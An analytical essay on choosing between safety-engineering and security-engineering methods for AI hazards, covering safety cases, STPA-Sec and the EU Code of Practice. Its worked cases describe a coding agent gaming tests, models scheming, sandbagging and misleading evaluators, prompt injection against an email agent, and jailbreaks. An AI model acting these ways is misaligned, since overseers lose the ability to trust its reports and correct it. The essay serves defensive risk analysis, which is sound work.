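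Khlaaf's remedy is the *operational design domain*, a description of the conditions in which a system is meant to work. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. Aviation authorities similarly certify a particular design against particular requirements, rather than a generic vehicle for every purpose. Khlaaf argues that a general-purpose model without such a domain has too many uses for anyone to assess. She proposes that analysts take one application at a time and consider its users and assets, the parts of the system through which harm could come, and the groups it might harm unequally.

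One of her examples is a skin cancer classifier whose training images do not properly represent people with darker skin. Her template rates this hazard 2B, the second of four severity levels and the second of five frequency levels. The analysts then add mitigations and rate the hazard again.

This should produce a better list of hazards for people who use the system as intended, but an attacker has no reason to stay inside the domain. If a company builds a cooking assistant on a general-purpose model, someone may still try to get weapon instructions out of it. The direction of harm is also unclear in that case, because an outsider attacks the model to hurt other outsiders. Khlaaf's scheme can cover such attacks by putting a threat model inside the safety assessment, but most of the analysis then happens in the threat model.

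The direction of harm also doesn't explain why the checksum stopped noise but not Eve, since both corrupted Alice's message from outside.

### Whether anybody intends it

Eve, unlike noise, acts with intent, and Lin and colleagues use that difference to divide the whole field into safety and security. They also describe how the two interact. An attacker who hijacks a self-driving car can cause a crash, so a security failure becomes a safety failure. In the other direction, a propagandist can exploit a model's known bias. Fixing a safety flaw can open a new way to attack the model, and publishing how a model works helps both those who debug it and those who want to break it.

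Their division helps assign responsibility, since a company may ban a malicious user but should help a confused one. It is less useful for choosing an analysis because developers often cannot see intent. A nurse and a poisoner may ask about a lethal dose in the same words. The division also places misaligned objectives under safety, although training can search for weaknesses in a test as persistently as an attacker. A developer who sees the label "safety" and measures how often a model fails under ordinary conditions may miss this, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face showed in July 2026.

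### Returning to established safety practice

Feakins and colleagues argue instead that AI researchers have taken the name "safety case" from safety engineering and left most of the practice behind. Most AI safety cases justify a finished model just before release, largely by reporting that tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft engine makers test their engines by firing birds at them, but the safety case for an engine also rests on decisions that engineers made throughout its design. Feakins and colleagues want developers to record their decisions from before training until they withdraw the model, including what they left out of the training data and why.

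They illustrate this with a model's knowledge of chemical and biological weapons. Developers cannot remove every trace of it from the training data, so they train the model with human feedback to refuse dangerous requests. That training is imperfect, so they add further training that teaches the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. In a second example, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported reducing scheming from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent.

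A hazard log should contain figures like these, but the remaining risk is harder to accept than it looks. An agent that takes 1,000 actions a day and schemes in 1 per cent of them would scheme about ten times a day. The measured rate also applies to real use only if the model behaves the same way when it isn't being tested, and a scheming model is the most likely to behave differently.

Feakins and colleagues point out that risk usually combines probability with severity, and the severity of human extinction seems infinite, so even a tiny probability of it would rule out any release. They suggest the British rule that risk must be as low as is reasonably practicable, under which a developer can stop reducing risk once further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. But if preventing extinction has infinite value, no effort is grossly disproportionate, so the developer could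 never stop. The rule helps only if somebody first puts a finite value on the harm or sets a separate limit on its probability.

The paper's sample argument is also incomplete, because its claim of no catastrophic impact rests on two hazardous events and the text contains no argument that these two are enough. This is fair in an illustration, and the notation used has symbols for unfinished parts and for places where a writer should justify confidence in a claim. A real case would need to justify the step from the two events to the whole system by explaining how the developer searched for other hazards and who checked the search. Where an opponent is also searching, even a good argument about the developer's search may not be enough.

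### Writing a safety case for security

Some security specialists also wanted to borrow the safety case. Alexander, Hawkins and Kelly (2017) examined how the method transfers to security and, as quoted by Feakins and colleagues, warned of "practical challenges" and "significant differences" between the two fields. They did not consider the differences insurmountable. They judged that writing a security case fits with how evaluators normally work, and that it would help to train staff and preserve an organisation's knowledge when the engineer who chose a defence leaves. Mohamad, Steghöfer and Scandariato (2020) reported in *Security Assurance Cases* that such cases were attracting significant interest.

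These benefits come from writing an argument down, so they apply whether the danger is corrosion or a thief. Writing it down does not make its premises easier to support. Engineers therefore need to know which premises change when there is an attacker.

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013), in *Security-Informed Safety*, worked this out for a device such as a medical infusion pump, which delivers a drug into a patient's vein. Their starting point is that the hazards stay the same. An overdose is the same hazard whether a bug or an intruder causes it, but its likelihood may be very different. Their review has four steps:

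1. Set out the existing safety case as claims, arguments and evidence. The top claim is that the pump delivers its service acceptably. Below it are claims that the pump is acceptable now and will remain so, that staff have configured it correctly and know how to use it, and that the pump the hospital bought matches the one that somebody evaluated.
2. Go through the claims and consider how an attacker could make each one false.
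3. Look for security controls that would support the threatened claims. For correct configuration, a standard American catalogue offers controls such as least privilege and requiring different people to make and approve a change.
4. Work out how these controls affect the design, and repeat the review. A password on the pump may keep an intruder out, but it may also delay a nurse in an emergency.

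The second step changes much of the case. The examples on the right below show the kinds of attack that Bloomfield and colleagues want analysts to add.

| Claim in the safety case | What an attacker might do |
|---|---|
| The purchased pump is the same as the evaluated one | Alter its software between the factory and the hospital |
| The pump will remain safe | Develop better methods, so that old controls weaken |
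| Engineers have dealt with its vulnerabilities | Corrupt a checking tool so that it inserts malicious code or omits findings |
| The pump delivers its service | Use the pump to attack other equipment, or steal information that helps with a later attack |

The third row matters most for AI. Safety engineers already ask whether their tools are accurate, but here they must also ask whether a tool is deliberately withholding results. A developer that uses one model to review another model's work must ask the same question.

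Alongside the review, the analysts carry out a risk assessment in eight steps. They set its scope, identify potential threats, and refine their description of the system until it is detailed enough to analyse. After a preliminary analysis, they work out specific attacks, concentrating on those with large consequences. They match attackers to these attacks and rank the results, then check whether the layers of defence are adequate and whether they assumed the right threats. Finally, they report to the people who depend on the system. Most of these steps follow the safety pattern with an attacker added, but the check on the assumed threats comes from the security pattern.

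Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish resilience to threats that designers planned for from resilience to all others, including those that designers dismissed as incredible or never thought of. Traditional safety methods deal with the threats that designers planned for. *Security-Informed Safety* (Netkachova and Bloomfield, 2016) explains why the others require a plan for recovery. Many safety systems in trains and power plants stop when something goes wrong. That is a good response to a fault, but it helps an attacker who only wants to stop the train. An AI agent that shuts down whenever it reads a suspicious instruction has the same weakness, because anyone who can send it an email can shut it down.

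They also recommend simulating attacks on systems too important to test live. The analysts then have to justify that the simulated attacks "adequately represent the possible attacks". This brings back the completeness claim as a premise about the simulation, but reviewers can at least see and dispute that premise.

### Starting from the state that makes harm possible

Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety method for accidents that arise from interactions between parts of a system, even when no part breaks. *Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) adapts it to security as STPA-Sec. Analysts who use STPA-Sec spend less time on who might attack and more on how the system could get into a state that an attacker can exploit.

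The steps can be illustrated with a shop owner's AI agent that sends invoices by email:

1. State the losses that the owner cannot accept, such as strangers obtaining customers' records. Then describe the system states in which the loss could happen. One is that the agent can send a record to an address that the owner has not approved.
2. Draw the system as a set of controllers. The owner instructs the agent, the agent operates the email program, and reports flow back to each of them.
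3. Take each action that a controller can perform and consider the four ways in which it could be harmful.
4. Work back to the causes of each harmful action, including faults and attacks, and design constraints that prevent it.

For the action "send an invoice", the third step might produce this table.

| How the action could be harmful | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent does not perform it | An invoice that is due never goes out |
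| The agent performs it when it should not | The invoice goes to a stranger |
| The timing or order is wrong | It goes out before the owner has checked the amount |
| It stops too soon or continues too long | The agent keeps sending records to a supplier whose contract has ended |

The hazard in the second row could arise because somebody planted an instruction in an email, or because the model confused two suppliers with similar names. In both cases, the agent must not send records to an address the owner has not approved. If ordinary software enforces this constraint, as in designs such as CaMeL, it also works against causes the analysts did not think of.

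The method's four kinds of harmful action cover every possibility in the sense that STRIDE's six categories do, so an analyst can fill in every row and still miss an example. The diagram in the second step also shows only the controls and channels the analysts know about. OpenAI's agents passed messages through a board they had made themselves, which a diagram of the intended system would have left out.

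### Four questions

None of these works gives a direct test for choosing between the safety pattern and the security pattern. The four questions below are a synthesis of the arguments so far, not an established method.

1. *Does the source of harm respond to the defence?* If it does, a failure rate that somebody measured before adding the defence may be wrong afterwards. People can respond without meaning any harm. A patient who finds that an assistant has become more reliable may stop reading the label on the bottle.
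2. *Does it search?* A source that makes many attempts and keeps what works will find rare weaknesses, so their rarity gives little protection. A search need not respond to anyone. The genetic algorithm that produced a radio instead of an oscillator did not know that it had a designer.
3. *Can its powers be bounded?* If someone can limit or reliably estimate the source's access, time, money and skill, a claim can cover every method within those limits. Otherwise, the developer should try to reduce what the source can reach.
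4. *Can a first failure be undone?* If so, monitoring and recovery can do much of the work. If not, the protection has to come before the failure.

When the source of a hazard neither responds nor searches, the safety pattern is usually enough. If it searches, the security pattern is needed, even when no person directs the search. The questions about limits and recovery then determine which parts of the security pattern are available. The table applies these questions to five cases.

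| Hazard | Responds to the defence? | Searches? | Can its powers be bounded? | Can a first failure be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives a wrong drug dose | Slightly | No | Rarely necessary | Only before the patient takes it |
| A user seeks weapons help through a jailbreak | Yes | Yes | Partly | Not the answer, perhaps the plan |
| An email contains a prompt injection for an agent | Yes | Yes | Its effects can, its wording cannot | Depends on the action |
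| A coding agent games its tests | Sometimes | Yes | Mostly | Usually, before release |
| A model misleads its evaluators | Unclear | Unclear | Poorly | Only while the developer keeps control |

#### A wrong drug dose

The safety pattern fits a chatbot that answers parents' questions about children's medicines. Suppose it gets 200,000 questions a month and one answer in 10,000 gives a dangerous dose, which makes 20 dangerous answers a month. If a separate program checks doses against a published table and catches three in four of these, five remain. The calculation holds because nobody is choosing questions that the program will miss. Khlaaf's design domain also helps, since a developer could limit the chatbot to medicines in the table.

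The parents' growing trust is harder to estimate. If the share who check the label falls from nine in ten to one in ten after the improvement, the number of dangerous answers that nobody checks rises from 2 a month to 4.5, even though the chatbot makes fewer errors. The developer has to measure what parents do as well as what the chatbot tells them. If the chatbot reads web pages, someone selling a supplement could also plant false doses there. The harm to the child would be the same, but its source would now be a person looking for weaknesses in the system.

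#### A jailbreak for weapons help

An attacker can keep rewording a request until the model complies, so refusal rates on a fixed set of attacks are weak evidence that its safeguards will hold, as Nasr and colleagues demonstrated. The developer can assume that a novice has at most a few thousand dollars and a few weeks, and then measure how long a more skilled team needs to get past the safeguards. It cannot do the same for a state laboratory, because outsiders don't know the laboratory's skill or budget. The developer may do better to argue that the model adds little to what such a laboratory already has.

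Whether the failure can be undone depends on what counts as the failure. The developer cannot take back an answer, but building a weapon takes many answers and many weeks, so the developer may still have time to close the account, repair the safeguard and warn the authorities. If a single answer supplies the missing step, the developer does not have that time.

The developer needs the security pattern to estimate how hard the safeguards are to break, and the safety pattern to estimate how many people would try and how much harm would follow.

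#### A prompt injection against an email agent

The person who writes the malicious email may get only one chance with a given victim, but he can practise on his own copy of the same agent. Nobody can bound what he will write, but the agent's possible actions are much easier to bound, and STPA-Sec focuses on those. An agent that can only draft replies causes little harm if it obeys him, because the user can delete the draft, but one that can send a payment needs software to enforce a constraint before the payment goes out.

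The answers become unclear when the owner lets the agent reply to anyone about anything. No simple constraint then separates an acceptable reply from a leak, so the developer must rely on a model's judgement as the main defence.

#### A coding agent that games its tests

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to write a function that sorts lists, then tests the function on three lists. The agent can pass by storing the three correct answers. It may also pass by chance with a faulty function, without malice or any awareness of the programmer. If each wrong attempt has an independent 5 per cent chance of passing, an agent that makes 20 wrong attempts has a 64 per cent chance of passing at least once.

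The programmer controls most of what the agent can do. She can make the test files read-only, limit its attempts and keep a second set of tests that it never sees. The poor solution still has only a 5 per cent chance of passing the second set if she uses it once, but if she sends the agent back whenever it fails, each retry gives a poor solution another chance to pass. A developer who uses the results to train the next model does the same on a larger scale, and the agent's behaviour may adapt to the checks.

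Safety methods remain useful for deciding how much to check the work. Reviewers can record in a hazard log how often they find gamed tests and in what kinds of task. A faulty sorting function is easy to replace before release, but the same fault in an infusion pump's software would justify far more checking.

#### A model that misleads its evaluators

Misleading evaluation results are the hardest case, because evaluators would need to know the facts they are testing for before they could choose an analysis. A misleading result may come from a random fault, a blind search for whatever pleased the graders, or evasion. The last two both involve a search, but the model responds to its evaluators only in evasion. The model's skill is also hard to bound, because developers normally measure skill by testing, and a model that underperforms on purpose will make the bound too low.

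A developer can borrow from the security pattern without deciding that the model is an enemy. It can record the model's actions with software the model cannot reach, so evaluators do not have to rely on the model's own account. It can check important results with several methods that would not all fail for the same reason. It can also assume the evaluation was wrong, then work out what the model could do after release and what would stop it. Some of the AI safety cases that Feakins and colleagues list take this approach, known as *AI control*, whose safeguards are meant to hold even if the model tries to defeat them.

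The safety pattern has a smaller role. Honest mistakes in evaluation are common, and a developer should record and count them. But the developer should not forecast deception by multiplying its measured rate by the number of future uses, because successful deceptions would be missing from the count.

### What developers have to do now

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, mixes the two patterns. Developers can use it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and its chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models. Signatories must always consider four risks: loss of control over the model, offensive hacking, harmful manipulation of people, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also look for other large-scale risks. They then write scenarios, estimate how likely and how severe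 each harm is, and compare the result with criteria they set in advance for accepting a risk. This process follows the safety pattern, and it has the same difficulty of knowing whether the search for other risks went far enough.

The same chapter follows the security pattern on theft. Developers must define a security goal that names the kinds of attacker their protection is meant to stop, including non-state outsiders and the company's own staff. This goal resembles RAND's security levels and works as a bounded attacker model. The Code is less explicit about limits for misuse. It requires safeguards to withstand adversarial pressure such as jailbreaks, and testers to draw out a model's abilities as well as the relevant misusers could. It also requires testers to reduce the risk that a model deceives them. A developer could comply more clearly by stating whose attacks its safeguards should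 withstand, and for how many hours.

Company frameworks have mostly tied safeguards to a model's capabilities. Feakins and colleagues compare Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels with the *safety integrity levels* of industrial engineering. The comparison holds only partly. As Khlaaf explains, an integrity level concerns the probability that a safety function fails when needed. The companies' levels set out the protection a model requires based on what it can do. They do not specify a failure rate, and such a rate would mean little against an attacker who searches for weaknesses, unless it came with a limit on the attacker's effort.

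Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 around risk reports and published safety roadmaps. Semafor reported that the company had eased its earlier restrictions, which included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Greenblatt had recommended risk reports in 2025 because he thought safety cases would encourage companies to argue for a conclusion instead of collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that building a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risk throughout development. A risk report doesn't have to claim that a model is safe, but readers still need to know which hazards it covers and what attackers it assumes.

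The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, hacking, and AI self-improvement. Its description of safeguards treats malicious users, misaligned models and thieves separately, which is close to sorting hazards by where the harm comes from. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules after the break-in at Hugging Face.

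OpenAI's criteria for choosing the three categories include whether the harm would be instantaneous or irremediable, which is similar to the question about undoing a first failure. OpenAI must also be able to measure the capability. This requirement is reasonable for deciding when a safeguard must take effect, but it makes the framework less likely to track the hazard of a model that misleads its evaluators. The framework puts *sandbagging*, deliberately underperforming on a test, among its research categories, outside the three that it tracks. A model that is good at sandbagging would also make the measurements in the three tracked categories too low.
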